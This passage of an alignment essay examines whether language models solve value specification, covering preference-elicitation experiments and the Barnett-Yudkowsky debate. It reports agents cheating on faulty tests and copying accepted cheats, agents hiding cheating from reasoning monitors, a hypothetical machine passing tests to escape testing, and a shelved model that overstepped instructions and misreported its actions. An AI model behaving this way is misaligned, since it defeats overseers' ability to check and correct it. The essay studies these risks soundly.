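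For the first and third tasks, the baseline was a small classifier that was trained on the same examples but couldn't read the explanations. In the negotiation task, the classifier would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. For the two-player games, the baseline was GPT-3 without a description of the objective. GPT-3 did worse on these games when the researchers shuffled the payoffs, so it may have partly relied on memorized textbook versions.

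Ten people also chose a negotiating style and labelled three examples of it. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the resulting agent 3.7 for matching their style, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained on the opposite labels. This is good evidence that a language model can sensibly infer what a brief instruction leaves out. But GPT-3 only judged behaviour against an objective that someone had already conveyed, and did not have to choose which missing details to ask about.

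### Interviewing people about what they want

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) came closer to Soares's example by having GPT-4 choose the questions. The model interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. The person and the model then separately answered new questions, and the researchers measured how much probability the model had given to the person's answers. The study had 388 participants, including those who used other methods, such as writing a paragraph about their preferences.

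In the sample interviews about bread, GPT-4 asked whether it is acceptable to steal to feed a starving child, to steal when you could afford the bread but the shop is closed, and to steal from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss. These questions concern need, alternatives and harm, not the weather or the shape of the loaf, which a learner with no knowledge of people would have no reason to leave out. The samples are the opposite of what Soares feared, although the researchers selected them.

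The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions in all three areas, although for email addresses only one of the three interview styles made a significant difference. Yes-or-no questions did better than user-written paragraphs in every comparison, but for the moral questions the study was too small to show that this advantage was real.

People's descriptions of their preferences were sometimes unreliable. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences, because earlier research had studied how machine-learning models can shift people's behaviour to make it easier to predict. They found no such effect, but five minutes of questions on a topic such as bread is a weak test of manipulation.

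GPT-4 could not have worked out each person's answers in advance. On average, participants disagreed about a question as much as a group split about 77 to 23. When the researchers had GPT-4 play imaginary people with different backgrounds, it imitated human answers well for articles and email addresses but not for moral questions. Both experiments used models much weaker than those of 2026, so these failures don't show that current models would fail too.

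### Where the assumptions come from

A language model can supply normative assumptions about what a person wants and which of her choices are mistakes. Suppose Ada orders cake and says she wanted salad. A model that has learned to predict what people write is much more likely to suggest that she gave in to temptation than that she hates everything she does. The second explanation fits the evidence perfectly, but people rarely offer it when they write about choices like hers.

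Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because writing is also behaviour. The model learns what people say others want, and its designers make a normative assumption when they treat those statements as true. This seems a far better assumption than a preference for short programs, since people often agree about what someone wants. Horter and colleagues' experiment with biased choices gives it some support.

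The assumption is weakest where people disagree or have never considered the question. Asking a current model about animatronics doesn't test this well, because its training text probably includes discussions of Soares's example. A strong optimiser could find outcomes that nobody has written about, and the model would have to extend human judgements to them. It might predict what people would say at first sight, even if they would regret it later. That would make it the human simulator from Christiano's work on eliciting latent knowledge, in a case where nobody can check the answer.

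### Whether MIRI expected this to be harder

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. Barnett considered values specified if a system could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and GPT-4 seemed close to doing that, at least in text.

Barnett cites two examples as evidence of what MIRI expected. In Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, someone wants their mother rescued from a burning building but asks only for her to be further from its centre. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse's instructions leave out most of what he cares about. Soares called this "pretty realistic". Language models, by contrast, usually do what their users mean.

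Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that predicting human approval had never seemed a hard problem for a superintelligence. He said that getting the full complexity of human wishes into the machine's preferences was a separate, harder problem, and compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that the post had never disputed MIRI's expectations about how well AI would understand human values.

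Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked how, specifically, good language ability would make superintelligence safer. It takes very little code to ask GPT-4 what is good, but another reply pointed out that the same is true of dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. The comparison overlooks that a language model can judge every step of an agent's training, as GPT-3 essentially did for Kwon and colleagues, while a stranger on the phone could not. But an agent trained this way maximises a reward based on the model's judgements, which risks the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

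Another objection in the comments was that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose it takes 60 bits to specify "what people value" within a machine's model and 50 bits to specify "what people approve of when they see it". If each extra bit halves the probability that training produces a goal, the second is favoured by about a thousand to one. A better model might reduce these to 30 and 20 bits, but the odds would stay the same. Nobody has measured these quantities, and real training may not follow such a simple rule. The example still shows why knowledge of human values needn't make a machine more likely to adopt them.

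Soares's 2015 report partly supports both sides. It begins by noting that a system able to work out what people intended will not necessarily do it. Near the end, Soares warns that a machine might know that its operators disapprove of its preferences and pass all their tests to escape the testing environment. Such a machine would understand people very well, so Yudkowsky did not invent this reading after language models appeared.

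But Soares also called ambiguity identification an open problem because the importance of brains "may not be obvious to the system". This supports Barnett, and language models have reduced this part of the worry the most. Barnett instead quotes Soares's statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is no easy task. That is weaker evidence, because the surrounding passage is about two other problems, which sensible answers to ethical questions don't solve. The machine's model of its operator may change until it represents her as just a collection of cells and atoms, and the machine may benefit from making her easier to please.

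The clearest surprise for MIRI was that AI could handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. Barnett quotes Bensinger's acknowledgement that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected this. The order matters because people can question and correct a machine that understands them while it is still fairly weak. Soares's report mostly discusses machines that are already powerful, for which a mistake could be irreversible.

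### Knowing a rule and following it

Several commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't also hold them. Another accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but said the worry had always been whether powerful systems would keep caring under strong optimisation, rather than merely seek approval. Good answers to ethical questions can't settle this. Observing what a system does when breaking a rule would help it succeed is more informative.

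In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test. The agents could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of those that saw it also cheated.

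Some of these agents may have misunderstood what their operators wanted, since they often cited the acceptance as permission. That explanation works less well for an experiment in which an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated. The gap isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

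One commenter answered Bensinger's request by suggesting that systems could be made to reason in text that people can read. Vaid cites 2025 work that shows a limit to this. When developers rewarded agents for reasoning that satisfied a monitor, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Knowing what the monitor would object to helped them avoid detection.

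In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Neither article establishes whether the model knew it was overstepping. But inaccurate reports made Soares's example of the friend in hiding so difficult, because an operator who trusts a machine's inaccurate reports has no reason to correct it.
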